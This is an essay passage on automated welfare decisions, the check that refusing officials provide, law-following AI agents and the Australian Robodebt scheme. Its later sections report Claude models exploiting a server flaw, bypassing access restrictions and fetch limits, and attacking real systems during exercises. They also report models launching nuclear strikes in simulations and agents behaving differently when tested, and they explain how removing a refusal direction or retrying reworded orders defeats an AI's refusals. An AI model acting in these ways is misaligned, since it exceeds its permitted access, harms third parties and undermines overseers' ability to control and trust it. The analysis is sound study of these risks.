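The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better than a right to a human one. Human decisions can also be opaque and biased, and they are harder to test. The South African case gives his argument some support. A caseworker who had to count every deposit as income would have refused the same people as the program did, but more slowly. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who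 gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley also does not call for a ban. He writes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but that someone should monitor them to make sure they meet constitutional requirements.

However, a right to a well-tested program can leave a wrongly refused claimant without a remedy. Suppose the office owes every claimant a program that wrongly refuses no more than 3 per cent of people like her. If the program meets this standard but wrongly refuses Marta, the office has met its duty to her, even though she still cannot pay her rent. She also needs a right to the correct decision in her own case, and someone must hear her claim.

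SASSA's warning about paralysis applies if officials must decide every person's case each month, but not if they decide only appeals. SASSA would need nearly 18,000 officials to spend ten minutes on each of 15 million people every month, assuming each official worked 1,700 hours a year. It would need about 2,000 to spend 20 minutes on each of 10 million appeals a year. At R400,000 each a year, those 2,000 officials would cost a little over 2 per cent of the grant's 2024/25 budget. More people would appeal if appeals worked, but fewer would need to if the program stopped counting loans as income.

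It is probably better, then, to give claimants a right to a first decision by a tested program and, if they dispute a refusal, to review by a person who can change the result. Most claimants would then receive no human decision, though those whose claims the program correctly approved would have little reason to mind.

### Putting the limits in the code

So far, a claimant has had to suffer a breach before anyone enforces her rights. A government could instead build some rights into its software as hard limits. For example, it could design the payment system so that it cannot stop Marta's money until 14 days after sending her a letter, or deduct so much that she cannot buy food. She would not need to discover a breach, find a lawyer or wait for an appeal court. The limits would also hold if the office put an AI agent in charge of her claim, as long as neither the agent nor a manager in a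 hurry could change them.

In this respect hard limits are stronger than rights that courts enforce afterwards, but they have to be precise. "Appropriate social assistance" is much harder to program than a period of fourteen days. South Africa's constitution also lets the state limit a right where this is reasonable and justifiable, and what the state must provide depends on its resources. A judge can reconsider both when circumstances change, but a program keeps applying the balance its author struck when writing it.

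SASSA's check was already a hard limit, and as far as anyone knows it worked as intended. It rejected anyone with more than R624 in deposits, whatever their explanation. The mistake was in how officials had interpreted "income" before any applicant filled in the form. The judge's definition would be much harder to program, because the software would have to determine whether a brother who sends R700 has a legal duty to support his sister. The court also struck down the rule that payments stop when the budget runs out, which would have been the easiest of all to program.

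Whoever writes a hard limit into the program to protect a right is the first to interpret that right, and a court may not review the interpretation for years. A language model could interpret the right case by case, but then its supplier would partly decide what the constitution means through its choices in training. A government that wants hard limits should publish them in words that a claimant can read, let a tribunal order changes to them, and keep old versions so that people can show which rule the program applied in their case.

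The most useful limit might be to make the software unable to stop a payment while a dispute about it is open, perhaps for up to two months so that nobody appeals just to keep the money coming. In South Africa, continuing a mistaken payment would cost the state at most R740, and a person whose mother had borrowed her bank account would have some money for food while an official found out whose money was in the account.

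## Enforcement when officials are no longer needed

A limit in the payment software protects Marta only until a minister orders someone to remove it and that person agrees. Rulers have needed their subjects as taxpayers and conscripts. They have also needed staff to carry out their orders, and staff have often found ways to avoid carrying them out.

Officials can also resist in ways other than open refusal. In September 1972 a White House lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, head of the American tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of President Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing. In February 1986 a Filipino general ordered Colonel Braulio Balbas to shell a camp held by rebels against Ferdinand Marcos. Balbas kept answering that he was still looking for maps or positioning his guns, and Marcos fled the country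 the next day. Other officials resign, or leak documents, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### Refusal, discretion and their record

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns were several times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This is probably partly because soldiers desert governments that are already about to fall, but a ruler whose troops refuse to fire has also lost the main means of staying in power.

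Most officials never face a crowd, but they use discretion every day. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make public policy, because they have more cases than they can handle and must decide which rules to apply strictly. If Marta's form is due on Friday and arrives on Monday, a caseworker may record it as on time. Ministers never approved this leniency, but it may be what makes the deadline tolerable.

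Discretion also lets officials favour people like themselves. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) studied speeding tickets in Florida, where patrol officers often write down a lower speed than they measured so that the driver pays a smaller fine. Minority drivers were less likely to get this discount, and Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42 per cent of the officers discriminated.

The record on atrocities is much worse. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, which made refusing unusually safe. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen stepped forward at first. More dropped out during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men told to shoot went on doing so, and they killed about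 1,500 people.

Officers have sometimes disobeyed an order that others carried out. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander told his officers to shoot anyone found outside after a curfew, including villagers who were coming home from work and had not heard about it. His men killed nearly fifty people in Kafr Qasim, but officers in neighbouring villages let people go home.

### Twenty people, a hundred people, three people

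A simple model shows why the number of officials might matter. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through *n* people, any one of whom can stop it, and each independently refuses with probability *p*. Then

P(order carried out) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each official independently refuses an order 5 per cent of the time, and a single refusal stops it, an order that needs 20 officials is carried out 36 per cent of the time, and one that needs 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. If software does most of the work and only three officials remain, each as likely to refuse as before, the order is carried out 86 per cent of the time.

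Almost every assumption in the model favours the officials. One is that a single refusal stops the order, which is true of a required signature but not of a firing squad. If each of the 500 men at Józefów had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the model would make at least one refusal practically certain. Some men did refuse, but the others carried out the order.

Rulers also choose their staff. If a government promotes loyalists until each refuses only 1 per cent of the time, a hundred of them are no more likely to stop an order than twenty were before. It can also replace anyone who refuses. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy refused and lost his job too, and the next official in line carried out the order.

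| People needed | Each refuses 5% of the time | Each refuses 1% of the time | 5%, with one replacement for each refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 78% |

In the last column, the replacements also refuse 5 per cent of the time, so the order fails at a post only if both the official and the replacement refuse. With one replacement available for each post, an order that would almost certainly have failed will probably succeed.

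Finally, people do not decide independently. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. Only 4 of 40 continued that far when two other supposed volunteers walked out first. Conformity can spread refusal or suppress it, so officials are more likely to all comply or all refuse than the model implies. In another version, somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. This result is particularly worrying for automated enforcement because nearly all the people still involved are only helping.

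So the percentages are not forecasts. But replacing a hundred people takes time, and other people notice. Nixon got rid of his prosecutor, but the resignations caused such an outcry that he had to accept a new one within two weeks. Much of the value of refusal is that it alerts other people, and a government can avoid this if it needs only three people and chooses them well.

Even a thousand AI agents may not replace the check that came from needing many officials to cooperate. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents in different legal jobs will probably run on a handful of base models, so their behaviour could be highly correlated even if they look like separate decision-makers. If they all run on one model that complies with an order, adding more agents adds no protection. The correlation could also help, since a model that reliably refused would refuse in every office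 at once, leaving the government with one very large obstacle to remove rather than many small ones.

### When nobody gets away with anything

Officials also limit how fully the law is enforced, because there are too few of them to follow every driver or check every payslip. Kolt describes how AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could remove this limit and allow "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest breach is found and punished. He worries most that this would end resistance to unjust laws, including civil disobedience. It could also obstruct legal reform, because people who want to challenge a law might be punished before they could put their case to a court. And it would give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents, whether a company that told them to overlook certain laws or a government that used them against dissidents.

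Civil disobedience might survive better than Kolt suggests if enforcement only meant punishment. People who break a law in protest often want to be arrested. Rosa Parks's arrest on a Montgomery bus in 1955 helped the civil rights movement, and instant identification by a camera would not have changed that. Prevention is a greater threat to civil disobedience. If the bus had automatically rejected her fare because the section for Black passengers was full, there would have been no arrest, trial or photograph. A government that wanted to protect civil disobedience could let machines detect every breach but forbid them from making breaches physically impossible, at least where a breach would not endanger anyone.

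Quiet breaches are harder to protect, because they depend on nobody finding out. In a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asks how people could have decided that cannabis should be legal if nobody had ever used it. When voters in Colorado and Washington legalised it in 2012, more than 40 per cent of Americans over 11 had tried it, nearly all illegally. He says much the same about same-sex relationships, which many American states once treated as crimes. If a society stopped every breach, its members would have to judge its prohibitions without knowing anyone who had ignored them and come to no harm.

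An old reply to this, which President Ulysses Grant gave in his 1869 inaugural address, is that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If every driver were fined for every mile per hour over the limit, drivers would soon complain to parliament. The reply is convincing for laws that bind people with influence, but much less so for a rule that affects only rent claimants. Strict enforcement would also have done little for gay men in 1950, when most voters supported the laws against them.

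Enforcing rules uniformly is, however, fairer in an obvious way. A study by Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the racial makeup of drivers stopped by police and ticketed by speed cameras in Chicago with that of the people using the roads. On a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of the drivers police stopped. Anyone who defends discretion because it leaves room for mercy has to address the possibility that officers show mercy unequally by race.

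Even enforcement need not be harsh, either. Legislatures often set penalties on the assumption that most people will escape them. Suppose claimants must report any change in income within a week, the penalty for being late is £50, and the office notices one late report in twenty. The expected penalty is

0.05 × £50 = £2.50

An AI agent that notices every late report raises the expected penalty for reporting late from £2.50 to £50. If parliament wants the same deterrent as before, it can cut the penalty to £2.50 and charge it for every late report. It can also write the caseworkers' leniency into the rule, for example by ignoring each claimant's first late report of the year, so that Marta benefits whether or not the official likes her.

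This works for leniency that lawmakers are willing to admit to. It cannot cover conduct that the majority still condemns, where tolerated breaches have done most to change the law. It therefore seems reasonable to welcome near-complete enforcement of speed limits and tax rules, where a breach harms others and the public broadly accepts the rule, and to resist it for private conduct and protest. But both would use much the same cameras and databases, so only law and politics would keep a government from extending near-complete enforcement to private conduct and protest.

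### Software that says no

Perhaps software could refuse unlawful orders when officials are no longer there to do so. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents that will not break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They consider this particularly important in government, where replacing officials with agents that obeyed any order would remove the check that officials provide.

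Fear of punishment helps to keep officials within the law, but it may not work on an AI agent. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI, and Kolt also doubts that threats of deletion or confiscation would. Kolt looks instead to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat its rules as standards for judging their own conduct, not merely as a way to predict punishment. An AI agent with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an agent. Developers already struggle to make agents follow instructions reliably, and an agent that behaves lawfully in tests may have learned only what the tests reward.

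Suppose a minister orders the AI agent that runs benefit payments to stop paying a town's residents, as punishment for joining a strike. The agent would need to check several things about the order, and the minister could get round each check.

| What the agent would check | How the order could pass |
|---|---|
| Whether the person giving it has the power to do so | The minister dismisses the official who objects and appoints another |
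| Whether a statute allows the action | The order calls the suspension a "review" |
| Whether the facts justify it | Staff enter false reports of fraud |
| Whether it singles people out unlawfully | Different agents each receive a harmless-looking part |

Human officials can miss these things too, but a caseworker in that town would know about the strike and might hear from a colleague that everyone on her street had received the same letter. An AI agent would need similar information, which means giving it wide powers to look into things it was not asked about. Few people would want a benefits program to read the local news for signs of misconduct by the minister.

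The agent would also wrongly refuse some lawful orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the agent refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about 100 and have only one unlawful order to catch. More than 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistaken, and officials would soon learn to override them without reading the reasons.

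Military law deals with a similar problem by setting a high threshold for disobedience. At the trial over Kafr Qasim, the court held that soldiers must normally obey but must refuse an order so plainly unlawful that a black flag flies over it. An AI agent could follow the same rule, refusing outright in flagrant cases and reporting doubtful ones to someone outside the chain of command. It would then stop a massacre but probably not the minister's "review", which it would report as one doubtful case among many.

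### Whose law, and whose software

An agent that follows the law needs a source for its interpretation of the law. In 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department advised the Central Intelligence Agency that waterboarding a prisoner would not violate the statute against torture. The department later withdrew the advice, but an agent that treated the government's lawyers as its authority would have accepted it. An agent that waited for a final court ruling might wait for years, as South Africa's grant applicants have. A government with a compliant parliament can also change the statute. Law-following AI would not protect against that, whereas some human officials have refused to carry out laws they thought wicked.

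At present, the companies that make the models decide how much weight the law gets. Kolt notes that legal compliance is not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that all models could in principle be required to have a special section that takes precedence over everything else. Kolt suggests that the law could be that section. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations objects that each laboratory publishes its own such document, and warns that rules which are not completely clear "risk becoming negotiable". But clarity limits how much detail a rule can contain, and an agent could not determine whether a benefit review was lawful from a rule short enough for everyone to remember.

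Kolt also notes that if AI agents come to write much of the law, an agent that follows the law will partly be following rules that similar agents produced. AI agents increasingly help to write statutes, and several Claude models helped to draft Claude's constitution.

Anyone who can alter an AI agent can stop it from refusing orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relations between people and AI as "layered", because the provider is always a third party that shapes how the other two interact. When a benefits agent refuses a minister's order, the minister can ask the provider to change the agent. If the provider gives in, every copy of the agent changes overnight. If it does not, an unelected private company has vetoed a decision by an elected government.

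The government may not need the provider's help if it can download the model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models, comparing each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, refusal depended on a single direction in that activity, roughly the average difference between its activity on the two kinds of request. When they removed this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. A government could make this change once and copy the altered model, whereas it would have to overcome soldiers' refusals one soldier at a time.

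Even if no one alters the agent, someone can easily repeat an order it has refused. Suppose it refuses a particular unlawful order 95 per cent of the time, far more often than the officials in the model do. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 40 per cent chance of getting the order through, and someone who tries fifty has a 92 per cent chance. If a police chief asked an officer fifty times to do something illegal, the press would probably report it. An agent could count the attempts, but only if the office lets it remember them.

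These weaknesses suggest that the state should protect the agent's ability to refuse as it protects other things it does not entrust to one person. The law could require both the minister and an independent inspector to approve any change to the agent, and the agent could automatically send the inspector a record of every refusal. A determined government could still dismiss the inspector, but it would have to do so publicly, which would alert people much as the resignations of Nixon's officials did.

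### Control first

Microsoft, by contrast, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

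This would still allow a payment agent to refuse to stop the strikers' benefits, provided it let the minister switch it off. It could not do what Walters and Balbas did, staying in post and quietly making sure that nothing happened. That loss is probably worth accepting. An official who stalls is one person with limited reach, whom colleagues can question and a court can judge later. Software that pretended to look for maps whenever it disapproved of an order would do so in every office that used it, and nobody could be sure that its judgment was sound.

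But "human control" does not specify which humans have control. If it means the minister, the strikers' benefits stop as soon as the minister finds a program that will comply. If it includes courts, parliament and an inspector, the minister's control has limits, and the agent must be able to tell whose instruction prevails when they disagree. A company can settle that for its own products, but for a state it is a constitutional question that a code of conduct for models cannot settle.

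AI agents already depart from their instructions and restrictions, which might look like the beginnings of an independent conscience. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did little real harm, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

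In these cases Claude broke or bent rules to get on with its task, which is nearly the opposite of what Walters did when he abandoned his task because it broke a rule. Claude was more like an inspector who has to close forty cases by Friday and forges a signature on the last one. In some more serious incidents, Claude attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic said that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, although in some cases they did attempt to stop the task. Those attempts are the nearest thing to refusal in the reports. But when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and attacked anyway.

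*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites war simulations in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and a model may treat a simulation as a game. Still, an official's disobedience is valuable mainly when it stops the state from using force it has no right to use, and these models disobeyed by using force.

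Knowing that an agent sometimes breaks rules does very little to show whether it would refuse an unlawful order. To test this, an office could give its agent a plainly unlawful order, leave it an easy way to comply, and see whether it stops, says why and reports the order to the inspector. The office should repeat the test with small changes of wording, and with lawful orders that look suspicious. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt because, as Kolt notes, AI agents often know when someone is testing them and behave differently.

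## How one automated scheme failed on all four: Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a program to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts that had no basis in law. The scheme became known as Robodebt. It used fixed rules, with no machine learning or AI agents, and its central rule was a division that anyone could do by hand. Australia had elections, a cabinet, an appeal tribunal, an ombudsman and independent courts, yet it took more than four years to stop a mistake that people could understand without technical training. A mistake in a score produced by machine learning would probably have been harder to catch.

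### Dividing by twenty-six

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing this fortnight gets help now. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported pay to the tax office, often only as a total for the financial year.

Human Services had compared the two records for years. When they didn't match, an officer could read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details, but the department did this for only about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt it planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department now asked recipients to explain a mismatch online. If they did not, the program spread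 the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as their real income.

Suppose a hotel worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. The program calculates her income as

(13 × $2,000 + 13 × $0) ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Suppose also that the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 (these rates are invented). With no income she was entitled to the full $550, but on $1,000 she would have been entitled to only $125. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of $5,525, and Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty. She had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefits then, so this does not reduce the debt.

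Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, whose wages the program averaged over a whole financial year. In evidence that appears in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, she described working full-time for the first half of that year and then claiming a student benefit.

### Five years and two settlements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
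| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme |
| September 2016 | The online system goes into full use |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the scheme is operating lawfully |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government concedes Amato's test case |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a first settlement |
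| July 2023 | A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reports |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a second settlement |

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), which approved the first settlement, states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and the first settlement added $112 million, including legal costs.

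The second settlement was worth $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and all the withdrawn debts, so it probably includes about $1 billion in debts that nobody had paid. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

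### The vote that never took place

The public never had a chance to consent to averaging. Parliament could have made it lawful only by retrospectively changing the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. The royal commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition inside and outside parliament. Members of parliament could have stopped the scheme at that point, but the government never put the change to them.

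Recipients did not agree individually either. Some logged on and confirmed the total their employer had reported, which was correct, without any warning that the program would average it. Many others never replied, and the program treated their silence as no objection. On Simmons's account, silence counts as consent only when people know that someone is asking. Human Services wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they might have stopped checking, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

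They also had little ability to withhold payment. A taxpayer who thinks the government is cheating her can hide some income, but Human Services could take the supposed debt out of people's current benefits or tax refunds.

### What the cabinet approved

Representation failed between officials and ministers. In February 2015 Human Services told two ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. One of them, social services minister Scott Morrison, signed the document and agreed that officials should work on that change. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. In it they wrote that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 in a portfolio budget.

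The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, while they prepared the proposal. So although the chain of authorisation looked complete, the committee had not knowingly approved the scheme Human Services went on to run.

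Morrison had agreed to the legal change a few weeks earlier, so he was well placed to notice that it had disappeared. The royal commission found that he took no steps to make sure the departments prepared it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he and three of the officials it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Ministers also had little political reason to look closely at the scheme. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the royal commission observed that politicians of both main parties had found anti-welfare talk useful in campaigns. To that extent representation was working, since ministers were doing what they thought voters wanted. But this gives little protection to an unpopular minority, which has to rely on procedure and rights.

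### Winning one appeal at a time

The procedure was unfair from the first letter. Human Services left the compliance team's phone number off the letter so that people would have to respond online. It asked for proof of earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. The burden of proof had shifted from the department to the recipient, who had to show that no debt existed.

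The appeals worked much better, at least for the people who made them. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions. But tribunal members could decide only the case in front of them, and Human Services accepted these defeats without changing the scheme or appealing. An appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone, which Murphy thought could have prevented much of the harm. The tribunal also did not publish its first-instance rulings on benefits, so people who appealed later could not easily find out that others had won.

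### Nobody to enforce the right

The recipients' rights were unusually clear. In Hohfeld's terms, the government had no power to create a debt by averaging, but private debt collectors pursued these debts anyway. The Federal Court later declared that such debts were "not validly made".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, could have exposed the problem in 2017. The office opened an investigation in January, while Human Services paused the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the royal commission, Social Services handed over the 2014 legal advice only alongside new, incorrect advice, and falsely said the plan had changed in between. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed.

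In 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the draft finalised.

Some officials objected. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that took office in 2022, lists public servants among those whose warnings ministers dismissed or ignored. Labor had an interest in blaming its predecessor, but the royal commission also recommended that the benefits agency listen to frontline staff when it designs new programs. Once the program was running, a caseworker who thought a debt was wrong could not stop the letter by refusing to sign it.

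### How it ended

The scheme ended because people who had received demands took the government to court. Madeleine Masterton sued first, in early 2019, but the government cancelled her debt, which left the court little to decide. Amato sued a few months later with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The government had to defend averaging before a judge, and in September the Solicitor-General, its second-ranking law officer, gave much the same advice as its lawyers had given in 2014. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. It had already announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

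The law firm Gordon Legal then brought a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

Labor had promised a royal commission before it won the 2022 election. The commission could compel witnesses and documents. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Lawyers for the recipients used the new evidence to reopen the compensation claim, which led to the second settlement. The remedy therefore depended on a lawsuit, an election, and an inquiry that the election made possible.

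### One mistake in 100,000 cases

Suppose 200 caseworkers decide 500 cases each, and each caseworker has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a rule that applies to every case. On average four of them misread it, so 2,000 cases go wrong. Now suppose one program decides all 100,000 cases, with a 2 per cent chance that its designers misread the same rule. The expected number of errors is the same:

0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000

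But the program never makes 2,000 errors. It gets every case right or every case wrong.

| Who decides | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance of more than 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 caseworkers | 2,000 | About 2% | Almost zero |
| One program | 2,000 | 98% | 2% |

Caseworkers' mistakes are easier to see than the program's, though most offices that bought such a program would be delighted with it. Two neighbours with the same income would get different answers from different caseworkers, and a supervisor would notice that most of the successful appeals came from the decisions of four caseworkers. A faulty program treats both neighbours alike, so comparing their cases wouldn't reveal the mistake.

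The example makes the caseworkers look more reliable than it should by assuming that they make mistakes independently. If they all followed the same faulty manual, they could all be wrong too. If the Australian government had ordered its officers to average everyone's income, they would have produced the same kind of false debts, though at 20,000 files a year they would have produced far fewer before someone sued.

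Checks on government can also share a weakness. Suppose four bodies review an unlawful scheme, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem. If they err independently, all four will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same department's account, and that account is misleading 30 per cent of the time, all four will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Robodebt was closer to the second case. The cabinet and the Ombudsman both relied on what the departments told them about averaging, and recipients mostly knew only what was in their letters. The tribunal reached its own view, but could not make the departments apply it in other cases.

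In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) makes a related claim about a hypothetical authority far more capable than the people it governs. Rost assesses governing institutions on six dimensions, including accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the institution, and whether they can contest its power. Rost argues that these work as independent checks when the gap in ability is limited, but become "correlated failures" when the gap is radical, because people can no longer follow what the authority is doing.

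Robodebt does not confirm this, because its calculation was simple division, which everyone involved could understand. It does show that checks can fail together because officials hide something, which is a much more ordinary kind of failure and an easier one to repair. The royal commission could work out what had happened once it had the documents, whereas in Rost's case reading the documents might not help.

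### Easier to reverse

Defenders of automation can reply that a single error is easier to find and undo than thousands of different ones, and Robodebt partly supports this. The government ended averaging with one decision, and one court declaration covered every member of the class action whose debt was based on averaging alone. By the time the government settled that case in late 2020, it had refunded $707.9 million, about 94 per cent of what it had collected. If 200 caseworkers had made the mistakes, each for different reasons, someone would have had to reopen every file.

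Even so, the refunds took a lot of work, because officials had to separate debts based on averaged income from other debts. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing under the first settlement, mainly because their debts were based on payslips and other evidence. Refunds also could not repair the worst harm. One mother told the court that her son had died by suicide after the government demanded money she said he did not owe.

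The reply is weakest on how the error would be found. Lawyers at Social Services had identified the problem before the program began, so knowledge inside government was plainly not enough to stop it. Someone outside government with a reason to object also needed to be able to see the rule.

### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and those on automation were rather cautious. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to audit them. Where departments automate decisions, it wanted them to explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts inspect the rules and algorithms. An expert inspecting Robodebt's rules would have found the averaging quickly.

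Parliament has acted more firmly on appeals. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The law that created it requires the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and revives a council that monitors the administrative review system. Publication would have helped the thirtieth complainant, but it does not force a department to apply a ruling to everyone else.

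The royal commission also recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to their budget proposals, and that the law require them to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman. Attaching the advice is probably the better safeguard, because ministers can then read it themselves instead of relying on an official to describe it honestly.

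From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their programs make and the kinds of personal information those programs use. Under this rule, Human Services would have had to reveal that it used tax data to calculate debts, but not necessarily that it averaged the data.

In 2025 parliament also retrospectively validated "income apportionment", an older and unlawful way of splitting the pay on a payslip between benefit fortnights, and set up a scheme to pay some affected people up to $600. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, this method started from payslips, and parliament at least debated and voted on it. But people whose past debts became lawful through that vote could no longer have a court declare them unlawful, as Amato had.

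Parliament passed a bill for Robodebt's victims in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government planned for the law to exempt the new compensation from tax and income tests, and payment was due by the end of the year (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without the exemption, the benefits agency might have counted the compensation as income and cut victims' benefits.

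## Whether good results can make machine rule legitimate

Robodebt gave wrong answers, so it can't settle whether an accurate government program would be legitimate. Suppose a program assessed everyone's income correctly, treated similar people alike and cost little to run. Its defenders could argue that it has output legitimacy, because a government earns its right to rule by solving problems well. If they are right, hearings, signatures and answerable ministers are worth having only when they improve the answers.

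### Laws that nobody enforces

Governments fail to enforce many of the laws that parliaments pass. Britain has had a minimum wage since 1999, but in 2018 David Metcalf, then its director of labour market enforcement, calculated that an average employer could expect an inspection about once every 500 years. Suppose Marta's warehouse searches its staff after each shift and doesn't pay them for the wait, which takes her pay below the minimum wage. The warehouse is breaking the law, but nobody is likely to check.

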